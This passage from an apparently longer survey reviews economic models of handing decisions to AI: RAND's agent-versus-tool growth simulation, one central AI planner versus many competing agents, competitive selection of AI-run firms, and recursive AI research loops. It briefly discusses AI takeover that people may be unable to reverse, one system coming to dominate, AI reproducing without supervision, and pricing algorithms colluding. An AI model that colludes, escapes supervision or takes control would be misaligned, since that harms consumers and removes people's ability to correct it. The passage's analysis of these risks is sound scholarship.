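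These are good reasons to expect a late reversal to be difficult, but they don't show that it would be impossible. Shareholders often know much less about a business than its managers do, yet they can dismiss those managers because courts will enforce the decision and other managers are available. If AI also ran the courts and the police, and people had no other system to replace it with, they might be unable to enforce their right to dismiss it. People's ability to intervene therefore depends both on how far AI outperforms them and on which institutions they still control.

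Growiec and Prettner's formal model can't settle the question because it begins at the moment of takeover and includes no way for people to regain control afterwards. A model of gradual delegation would need to include the cost of reversing it at each stage. In the example, that cost is small at first, so people could try AI decision-making and withdraw cheaply if they noticed a problem early enough.

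### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by RAND, estimates how much growth an economy might give up by keeping AI in an assisting role. It compares two imaginary economies that start out identical. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but can't work by itself. In Agent World, AI agents can replace people in both production and research, and firms create more of them by buying compute. Each agent does as much productive work as one to ten people.

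Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI parameters, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation. He drew 1,000 combinations of values with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each parameter's range, and simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 for each combination.

| | Average annual growth, 2025–2045 (mean of all runs) |
|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% |
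| Agent World | 5.8% |

Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and by 2045 its GDP is on average about 3.6 times as large. A few runs with extremely fast growth raise these averages. The median difference is 2.6 points, which would make Agent World only about two-thirds larger after twenty years. In 2% of the runs, Tool World grows slightly faster, because Agent World has too little compute and its agents are inefficient. The most important parameter is the number of agents that a unit of compute can support, which Sytsma varies a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01. The averages therefore depend heavily on the ranges he chose.

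Sytsma notes that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, since he defined Tool World as an economy limited by its human population. He also assumed that agents are safe and perfect substitutes for workers, and that the economy adjusts without disruption. He expects Agent World would grow considerably more slowly if people and agents were complements instead.

One of his results supports Growiec and Prettner's view that partial automation achieves little, but less than it first seems to. When agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grows only marginally faster than Tool World. When they make up at least 90%, its lead reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Much of that jump is arithmetic, because people and agents are interchangeable researchers in this model. If half of all researchers are agents, there are twice as many researchers as there would be with people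 alone. At 90% there are ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many. Growth accelerates because the research workforce is so much larger, not because the last slow human has been removed from the process.

The equations also don't treat decision-making as a separate task. An economy in which agents do nearly all the work while people set the direction is not Tool World, where agents do no work, and it isn't clearly Agent World, where they are fully autonomous. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of what AI labour might add to growth under favourable assumptions. They don't measure how much growth would be lost by keeping people in charge.

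The study is more informative about the incentive to develop autonomous AI. In Sytsma's median run, with a discount rate of 8%, it is worth about 60% of annual GDP for agents to be able to start replicating themselves one year earlier. A government that believed this figure would find delay very expensive, even without a rival. Sytsma models a single economy, so the estimate excludes the competitive pressure that Growiec and Prettner describe.

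AI use in 2025 was somewhere between the two worlds. Sytsma describes language models that assisted programmers, as well as early forms of autonomy, such as AI that ran experiments or managed other AI systems, and notes that adoption varied widely between businesses. In these examples, firms delegated tasks and some supervision, which is far from letting AI decide what to produce or where to invest.

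## One AI planner or many AI agents

If AI makes the main economic decisions, one system could make them all, or many systems could make them separately. Most growth models leave out this distinction by using a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses consumption and investment for the whole economy to maximise a single stated objective. The planner knows what every input can produce and can count on everybody to carry out the plan.

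In the AK economy, where machines do all the work and each unit of capital yields *a* units of output, the planner's choice fits on one line:

growth rate = (a − δ − p)/η

Here δ is depreciation, p is the planner's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *a* is one third, δ is 5%, p is 2% and η is 2, the economy grows by about 13% a year and the planner invests 55% of output.

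### When a market gives the same result

Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches the same allocation as a planner, so economists often solve the planner's simpler problem instead. This result rests on two welfare theorems, which *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses as a benchmark for markets where AI does the buying and selling. By the first theorem, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. By the second, a market can reach any such efficient outcome if people start with the right distribution of wealth. But if one investor owned every robot, the market could be efficient and still give most people very little, which a planner who cared about everyone equally would not choose.

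The theorems require complete markets, meaning that people can trade every good for every future date and circumstance. A bakery could, for example, insure itself today against its AI failing in ten years. The theorems also require that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, and that nobody's actions affect others except through prices. Research usually violates this last condition, because one bakery pays to find a better way of kneading and every bakery can then use it. A market is therefore more likely to match the planner in production than in research.

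AI shoppers can misjudge what their owners want, because nobody can specify a person's preferences completely. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small relative to the market and the AI's mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If 10,000 AI agents each misjudge their owner's demand for bread by about 10%, total demand is off by only about 0.1% when their errors are independent. But if they all run the same model and err in the same direction, total demand is off by about 10%, and bakeries make too much or too little bread.

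### Hayek's objection

A planner also needs to know what to produce and how. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the long debate about whether a planner can know this. Ludwig von Mises argued from 1920 that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, so planners couldn't work out their best use. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set suitable prices and production targets itself.

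Friedrich Hayek responded in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could ever have enough information. Much of the information needed is local and soon out of date, such as which lorries are travelling half empty or who has surplus stock. Some is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words, as when a baker feels that the dough is ready. A market doesn't need to collect this knowledge in one place. If a harvest fails, the price of flour rises, and bakeries use less flour without having to know why.

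Hayek's objection applies directly to growth models with a planner, because the economist "assumes the problem away", in Hayek's phrase, by giving the planner the production function.

### How AI could move decisions to the centre

Some writers think AI removes the obstacle. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang's claim that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue more narrowly that AI weakens two reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. It can turn tacit knowledge into data, for instance by learning from recordings of skilled workers, and it can process far more data than a human manager.

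Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could each be running a café in a chain. Each party can make an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns the café has more reason to make that effort, because they can still earn something from it if negotiations with headquarters fail. If headquarters owns both cafés, the managers lose this fallback, but headquarters can coordinate the cafés.

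Let coordination multiply the value of a manager's effort by *m*, and let *f* be the fraction of its uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. The rule for dividing the proceeds gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager and headquarters can earn together and ½ to what the manager can earn alone. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive if m/6 exceeds 1/6 + f/2, or

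m > 1 + 3f

If managers can earn nothing on their own, any gain from coordination is enough. If *f* is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of their effort by more than 60%. Central ownership may be better even if the gain is smaller, because it also encourages headquarters to put in more effort.

The result reverses if managers can't transfer their knowledge, which is Hayek's case. An oven is useless to headquarters without the manager who knows how to run the café, so headquarters gains no coordination by owning it and only discourages the manager. AI changes the outcome by turning the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own.

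Headquarters must also be able to use what it owns. With *n* similar cafés, of which headquarters can process information from a share *c*, the condition becomes

m > (1/c) · (1 + f(n + 1)/(n − 1))

For a hundred cafés and an *f* of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of managers' effort by about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all the cafés, by about 2.4 if it can handle half of them, and by 12 if it can handle only a tenth.

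Transferable knowledge doesn't have to move to the centre, however. In a two-party version of the model, which Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at a workshop, the best owner of such knowledge depends on whose effort matters more. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb adds that knowledge could also flow outwards. He points out that much of a franchise's expertise in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, and that a café owner with good enough AI might no longer need it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but expect coordination to favour the centre when local decisions strongly affect one another.

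A more serious limitation is that managers in the model can coordinate only through headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig justify a central hub partly because it needs fewer links. A hundred cafés need only a hundred links to headquarters, but 9,900 if each café deals directly with every other, counting each direction separately. This advantage would matter little if AI agents could negotiate a contract in seconds. The model therefore excludes direct coordination, the arrangement that AI might improve most.

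The evidence so far comes from companies. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each store should mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples fit the theory, but such companies plan only their own operations and use market prices for flour, rent and labour, so they don't show that a planner could do without prices. Goldfarb also doubts that conclusions about command economies follow from a model of the firm.

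### Planning for smarter agents

AI also makes the rest of the economy more complicated. The condition for many cafés depends on the share of them that headquarters can handle, *c*. If headquarters' capacity and the number of decisions both grow tenfold, central control becomes no easier. It becomes harder if the planner has to consider how every pair of decisions interacts, because ten times as many decisions form about a hundred times as many pairs.

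Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines could increase the number of situations a planner has to consider. They still expect centralisation to increase, partly because communication keeps getting cheaper and studies up to 2025 found that a single AI agent often did better than a group. Those studies tested early agents on limited tasks, so they are weak evidence about how to run an economy.

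Whether planning gets harder depends on who is being planned for. People's tastes don't become more complicated just because computers improve, so planning for people should become easier. Independent AI-run firms are harder to plan for because they can invent products the planner didn't foresee or exaggerate their needs to get more resources. A planner that ran the factories through copies of itself might avoid the exaggeration, but it would still have to combine all their information.

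Even a single planner would leave some decisions to local systems, because a signal takes minutes to reach Mars and some trading programs and drones have to react within milliseconds. But local systems can all pursue the same objective, so dispersed decisions don't necessarily imply a market. The economist Daron Acemoglu considers decentralisation desirable even with powerful AI, but argues in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023) that preserving it may require regulation.

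### Why one system might come to dominate

Growiec and Prettner expect AI decision-making to become concentrated because one program can run on every available computer. If several developers built AGI at about the same time, the best system could attract more computing hardware and use it to improve itself further. Growiec and Prettner think that one system might eventually dominate the rest.

They don't model this process, but the equation for self-reinforcing growth, dA/dt = kA^q, shows what it requires. If two systems follow this equation and one starts 10% ahead, the lead stays at 10% when q is 1. When q is ½, the lead shrinks to about 0.3% by the time both have improved a thousandfold. When q is 2 and the slower system takes a year to double, the lead grows to 22% after one year and 57% after eighteen months, and in less than 22 months the leader is eleven times as capable as the other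 system. A small percentage lead therefore grows by itself only if q is above 1. Otherwise the leader needs a further advantage to widen it, such as more computing hardware.

Imitation works in the opposite direction, because rivals can copy published or stolen software as cheaply as its developer can. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely if several models compete and regulators allow open ones. Copies of a single program would concentrate decisions only if they shared an objective or answered to the same owner. Ten thousand copies could run ten thousand bakeries and still compete for customers if each pursued its own bakery's profit.

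Hadfield and Koh give a reason why many AI agents might have the same owner. Human firms stay limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and may shirk when nobody is watching. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. What one agent learns on the job can also improve all its copies, which gives large firms an advantage. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling costs of keeping many different skills within one firm can cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few very large ones.

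### Many agents and cheap transactions

The same improvements can help small firms. A bakery makes its own deliveries if hiring and supervising a driver costs less than finding a carrier and agreeing on terms. AI could reduce both costs, so whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make market transactions much cheaper by comparing products and checking prices for their owners, which would bring real markets closer to the ideal markets assumed in the welfare theorems.

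Other papers describe what such an economy might look like. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) imagines AI scientists from different organisations paying one another for the resources they need, under market rules that people design in advance. *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) proposes specialised agents that coordinate by negotiating rather than through a hierarchy, so that progress depends more on creating useful agents than on building larger models. This view of where AI's value will come from is a starting assumption of the paper, so the paper can't show whether many agents would outperform one.

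Lower transaction costs do not always lead to better transactions. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. If a good match depends on many characteristics, small errors in the clones make the results worse than if each person had met just two others. Pricing algorithms have also learned in experiments to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations after 2017 suggests the same. Lower transaction costs could therefore bring an economy closer to complete markets while collusion gives sellers more power over prices.

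### Competition for growth

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo is concerned about what competition would do to AI-run firms even if the AI worked exactly as intended. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, presents a thought experiment in which governments hardly restrain markets and technology is extremely advanced. Firms that grow faster take over a larger share of the economy, whatever their founders wanted. Growth depends on the earnings a firm retains:

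retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Competition therefore favours firms that keep every deduction small. Pueyo expects wages to fall to what workers need to survive, or to zero if machines are cheaper. Payments to households would disappear too, because firms owned by other firms, or by nobody, could reinvest everything. Most of the remaining demand would come from firms buying equipment from one another.

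The AK model shows how strong this selection could be. With *a* and δ as before, a firm that reinvests everything grows by 28% a year, while one that gives half its output to households grows by about 12%. If they start at the same size, the first is about sixteen times as large after twenty years. If firms that reinvest everything start with 1% of all capital, they own half of it after about 33 years.

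Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. Their machines can produce either consumer goods or more machines, and some tend to favour machines. If firms can't reliably tell which ones do, prices no longer direct resources to people's needs. In the only stable outcome, consumption falls to catastrophic levels. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post on an earlier draft, suggests two changes that might prevent this. Rising costs could slow the growth in the number of machines, and people could control them with a wider range of contracts.

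The traits that selection favours also depend on who does the selecting. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between firms and between armies will favour AI with undesirable traits. Boudry and Friederich disagree in *The Selfish Machine*, arguing that people can deliberately select obedient AI systems, as breeders do with animals. They share Hendrycks's concern about AI that reproduces without supervision.

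In Pueyo's scenario, nobody makes this choice, because he assumes that political restraints on the market are nearly absent. This assumption is the weakest part of his argument, since shareholders can insist on dividends, and a tax that slows every firm's growth equally gives none of them an advantage. Pueyo replies that governments also compete internationally and that AI-run firms could influence what people want. He thinks income for people who contribute nothing to the firms would be unstable in a competitive economy. The threat to household income is plausible where firms can escape taxes and shareholders' demands, but competition alone doesn't make it inevitable.

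### What changes in the growth path

Whether one planner or many agents run the economy affects how much it invests. With the numbers used for the planner, investment is 55% of output and growth is 13%. A market in which households share the planner's preferences and own the machines gives the same result if the conditions of the welfare theorems hold. If selection favours reinvestment, as Pueyo expects, investment approaches 100% of output and growth approaches 28%, but people consume almost nothing. Total growth might be lower than that, because firms can expand at one another's expense, and Pueyo is unsure whether maximizing each firm's growth maximizes total growth. A dominant firm might invest less than the planner, because producing more would lower the price of everything it sells.

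Ten rival laboratories that keep their results secret may all solve the same problem, so the economy pays ten times for one discovery. A single planner could give each laboratory a different problem and share every result immediately, but it may also repeat the same mistake everywhere. If each approach has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, while ten copies that all choose the same approach still have a 20% chance. A planner can also try several approaches, but only if it recognises that they are worth trying.

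Rival agents may also spend resources on conflict. If conflict uses up a fifth of output in the AK economy and firms invest half of the rest, growth falls from about 12% to 8%, even if the conflict destroys nothing. A single planner avoids this loss once it has no rivals, though the contest to become that planner could use up a lot of resources.

Many agents might avoid some of the losses from conflict by agreeing not to fight. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that can read each other's code before they act. Each can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, and otherwise don't". Neither side gains by replacing its program with a more aggressive one, because the other would stop cooperating. The agreement works only if each side can check that the code it has read is the code its rival will run.

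## AI that improves AI: the research feedback loop

In the examples so far, technology was fixed, so a planner or a group of competing firms could grow faster only by investing more. An AI that also does research on AI adds another source of growth, the self-improvement loop that Good described. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends mainly on two properties of research that economists first studied when people did all of it.

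### How research produces technology

Most models of the loop start from an idea production function, an equation that gives the speed of technological progress for a given research effort. The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual one in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ, which stood for depreciation in earlier equations, now measures how productive each researcher is.

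The exponent λ measures crowding. If it were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress in a year. In practice, some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, so λ is probably below 1. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make 62% more progress, and ten times as many make about five times as much.

Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, and the exponent β measures how strong this effect is. At β = 0.5, if the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of technology falls by 29% each time technology doubles. For any β above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing exponentially.

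In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially anyway because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew too. The growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. That requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, technology grows by 1.4% a year when the research workforce grows by 1% a year. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Input must be cumulative because technology builds on all the work done so far. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100.

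Both exponents are hard to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the methods in *Estimating Idea Production*, with case studies ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software, and warn of many difficulties in making the estimates.

### Replacing the researchers

Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Let A be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much research work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computation, and let C be the compute available for research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is therefore L = C × A, and the idea production function becomes

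dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this becomes the equation for self-reinforcing growth, dA/dt = kA^q, with q = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if q is above 1, so λ must exceed β. Ideas still get harder to find, but each improvement now also adds researchers, and λ exceeds β when the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. According to Ord, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (in 1985) and Hans Moravec (in 1999) made the same substitution in equations where AI sped up Moore's Law.

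The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| q | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
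| Time to infinity | 7.7 years | never |

In the left-hand column, all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 7.7 years. In the right-hand column, the total time grows without limit. AI still becomes a thousand times as efficient within about 20 years, but progress keeps slowing down.

Ord objects that this is strictly a model of what he calls a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who are no more intelligent than the first ones. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent, and would presumably do some of each kind of research.

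It is a lower bound only if λ and β stay constant, though, and λ may fall. With λ fixed at 0.7, a billion times as many researchers would make progress two million times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the formula cannot plausibly hold at this scale, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. In the left-hand column of the table, the doubling times would start to lengthen once λ fell below 0.5. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but its argument weakens any forecast that applies λ from human research teams to billions of AI systems.

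### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. In Ord's paper, r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which appears here as q. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use r for the returns to research, which is λ/β in the simplest case. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. Their values can differ, though. In the accelerating case above, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4.

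The ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates, either. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, and a loop whose first doubling takes a year reaches infinity after 5.3 years. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but a loop with the same first doubling time takes 15 years. When both exponents are low, extra researchers add little and ideas get harder to find only slowly, so the pace changes less from one doubling to the next.

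Davidson and Houlden also multiply λ by the weight of labour in research, because testing new algorithms takes compute as well as labour. If that weight were 0.7, the ratio in the accelerating case would fall from 1.4 to 0.98, just too low for growth to accelerate.

### A loop that improves only software

The cases in the table describe a loop in which AI improves only software, meaning everything that makes AI better except compute, including training algorithms and data. This loop could start first and run fastest, since nobody has to build anything physical. But it isn't clear that it would accelerate. Estimates of λ/β for AI software lie on both sides of 1, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out, and the data behind them are poor.

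Davidson and Houlden simulate the loop from the day an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour. With λ at 0.7, the idea production function implies that progress would immediately become about 117 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden expect it to become only about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because the company has no more compute for experiments than before.

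After that jump, the returns to research determine whether progress speeds up further. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of these returns is 1.2. They also assume that software efficiency has a limit, and that returns fall by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until they reach zero at that limit. Returns that start at 1.2 therefore fall to 1, where acceleration ends, after a sixth of the possible doublings. If the limit is a ten-billionfold improvement, which is near the middle of their range, this happens when software has become nearly fifty times as efficient. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

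Davidson and Houlden's simulations give a chance of about 60% that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, to which they think software and compute contributed about equally. An eightfold speed-up of software would therefore produce four years of progress in one, even if the pace never rose again. So the three-year result depends at least as much on the size of the initial jump as on whether λ exceeds β, and the loop could still bring several years of very fast progress if λ does not exceed β. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

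### What growing compute adds

In reality, compute grows. The total computing power of all AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures quoted in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarize their research for general readers.

If λ is above β, extra compute brings the explosion forward. If λ is below β, growing compute stops the loop from running down. Take the slowing case from the table, where λ is 0.5, β is 0.7 and the returns to research are therefore 0.71. A doubling of compute doubles the amount of AI research labour. In time, the extra labour raises software efficiency by 0.71 of a doubling, which increases research labour again, which raises efficiency by a further 0.51 of a doubling, and so on. Altogether, one doubling of compute leads to

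1/(1 − λ/β) = 3.5 doublings of research labour

If compute kept doubling every seven months, research labour would eventually double every two months. This growth would be very fast but only exponential, since the doubling time would stay at two months. In the borderline case, where λ equals β, steadily growing compute makes software's growth rate rise without bound, although the level of software remains finite at every date.

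This calculation takes the growth of compute as given. Companies can add compute by making better chips or more chips, and AI could speed up both.

### Better chips, and more of them

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two loops that could run alongside the software loop. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at the companies that develop chips and chipmaking machines. The same number of factories can then make more powerful chips, which run more AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and operate the factories, so the number of chips grows as well.

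The authors expect AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. They expect chip technology to come next, because specialists at other companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on to one another. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots. The loops also have different delays, from about three months to train a new AI model to several years to build a chip factory.

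The strength of a loop again depends on how many times output doubles for each doubling of input. Since AI research labour is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips, doublings in the three add together. If the returns are 0.7 in software and 0.5 in chip technology, neither loop accelerates alone, but their combined returns are 1.2 and growth accelerates. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this rule to estimate how likely acceleration is once AI has automated each kind of work.

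| Loop | Returns | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance that it accelerates with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

These probabilities are personal judgements from what the authors call a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other ways people might slow the process. The figure for chip technology starts from a historical estimate of about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs. Counting only the inputs that AI could supply lowers this to about three. The authors then raise it to about six because more compute also lets companies train more capable AI, and lower it to about four because chip ideas get harder to find. They reduce it further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think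 today's chip technology is approaching its physical limits. Each step is reasonable, but the result depends on several rough corrections.

For chip production, the authors argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. This gives returns of exactly 1, as in the AK economy, so small influences decide whether the loop accelerates by itself. Improvements in robots push the returns above 1, while scarcer raw materials push them below. The combined estimate is more certain because, if production alone has returns of 1, any positive returns in software or chip technology are enough for the three loops together to accelerate.

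The number of feedback loops an explosion needs would also affect who controls it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If the explosion also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it required a large expansion of production, countries with a strong industrial base or looser regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, might play a larger part. By this reasoning, slower explosions are less likely to leave one system or company in charge.

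### When the economy pays for research

This research costs money, which better AI can help earn. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the research loop and the rest of the economy together. It represents research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, who can improve software, and better software lets the same chips run more of them.

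Two feedback loops counteract the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector speed up research in others. In the economic loop, a richer economy can buy more computers for AI research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

AI doesn't have to do all the work for this to happen. In each sector, AI does some share of the tasks that workers used to do, and people do the rest. The model combines the tasks using the Cobb-Douglas formula, so more of one task can always partly make up for less of another. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in a sector, doubling AI labour raises the sector's total labour input by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

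In a simplified version of the model, the condition for explosive growth depends on how much further AI labour results from doubling the amount of AI labour. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI performs, assumed to be the same in every sector, and let *s* be labour's share of income.

In software research, labour input rises by *f* of a doubling, so software efficiency rises by *f* times the returns to software research. Chips improve in the same way. In the production of goods and services, extra AI labour raises output directly, and firms reinvest part of that output in other equipment, which raises it again. The full effect on output is *f* of a doubling, and the economy's spending on computers grows with its output. Finally, AI labour speeds up research on all other technology, which also raises output. Here too reinvestment enlarges the effect, by a factor of 1/*s*. Adding everything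 up, growth is explosive if

*f* × (r_software + r_chips + r_other/*s* + 1) > 1

where each r is the returns to research, λ/β, in that field. The first two terms in the brackets are the technological loop and the last two are the economic loop.

The formula also covers simpler cases. If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the condition is r_software > 1, which is the same as λ > β. If AI does all the production but no research, the total is 1 and the economy grows exponentially, as the AK economy does. Adding any automated research then raises the total above 1. This fits Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that Jones-type models generally give explosive growth once output can buy more labour. They think the argument deserves weight because these models also explain growth before the Industrial Revolution and the steadiness of recent growth reasonably well.

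The economic loop matters most if the research loop is weak by itself. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one alone. With returns of 0.9 in software, a loop confined to software would slow down. If the economy also spent part of its growing output on computers, and AI did enough of the work of producing that output, the two loops together could accelerate.

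### The calibration

Davidson and colleagues' condition depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each sector and the share of tasks that AI performs. Using published estimates of those returns, they conclude that growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of tasks in every sector.

The simplified formula gives about the same threshold. If the returns to research are 1 in software, 5 in chips and a third in other technology, and labour earns 60% of income, the terms in brackets add up to about 7.6, which puts the threshold at 1/7.6, or 13%. Chips account for two-thirds of the total, so the threshold depends heavily on their past rate of improvement. AI would have to perform 18% of tasks if the returns to chip research were 3, and 28% if they were 1.

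For the same reason, it matters which tasks AI takes over. In the simplified formula, automating a given share of chip research contributes five times as much as automating the same share of production. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in their summary. On either figure, an economy that has automated a little chip design could be closer to explosive growth than one that has automated much of its shop and office work.

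They also find that automation affects growth very unevenly. The economy's long-run growth rate doubles when AI performs 8% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive with only another five percentage points. This happens because each doubling of AI labour leads to a partial doubling, which leads to another, as with growing compute. In the simplified version, when AI performs 8% of tasks, each doubling leads to about 0.6 of another, and the series adds up to 2.5 doublings. At 12%, each doubling leads to about 0.9 of another, and the series adds up to almost 11.

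In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The 5% matters a great deal if the returns to software research are close to 1. Software research alone would then leave the economy near the threshold, while adding the other sectors brings the total in the formula above to 1.3. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output.

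The 13% figure applies only if AI performs those tasks without people, at a scale that grows with compute, and the economy keeps getting the same percentage gain from each further doubling of AI labour. Growth would not necessarily take off as soon as chatbots could help with an eighth of office work. Nobody has yet tested the full condition against data on the economic loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists such an estimate as future work, along with a model that separates research on software, hardware and data.

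The result depends most on the assumption that tasks can always make up for one another. Suppose AI performs 13% of the tasks in a research laboratory and the amount of AI labour grows a thousandfold. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the laboratory's total labour input becomes 2.5 times as large, and it keeps growing if AI labour does. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is ½ instead, total input rises by 15% and then stops, because people still have to do the other 87% of the work. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are probably important in the real economy. They reply that the share of automated tasks need not stay at 13%, and that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

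## What more intelligence adds to output

In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth can become explosive without any AI worker becoming smarter. Like most models of the research loop, it describes what Ord calls a labour explosion. A model of an intelligence explosion would have to specify what a smarter researcher or planner contributes that more researchers or planners of the same ability would not.

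### Number, speed and quality

A company with more compute can run more copies of an AI system, run each copy faster, or run a system that thinks better. The first two are often interchangeable. Ten AI accountants can check ten sets of books in the time that one takes to check one set, and so can a single accountant working ten times as fast. Speed is more useful when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, because extra copies would have to wait. It also avoids the crowding that can occur when many copies work at once.

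The quality of researchers matters most when a problem is too hard for nearly everybody. Suppose an ordinary researcher has a 1% chance of solving a problem within a year and a brilliant one has a 90% chance. About 230 ordinary researchers working independently would do as well as the brilliant one. If an ordinary researcher's chance is one in a million, matching the brilliant one takes about 2.3 million, and if the chance is zero, no number is enough. Copies of one AI would do worse than these figures suggest, because they tend to fail in the same way.

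Even a modest gain in the quality of AI research could keep the research loop from slowing. In the slowing example, where λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, each doubling of software efficiency takes 15% longer than the last. If each doubling also made the average AI researcher 15% more productive, through better ideas rather than more efficient computation, the doubling time would stay constant, and any larger gain would make growth accelerate. The gain would have to recur with every doubling, because a single jump in quality would speed up the loop only once.

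### Better choices and new possibilities

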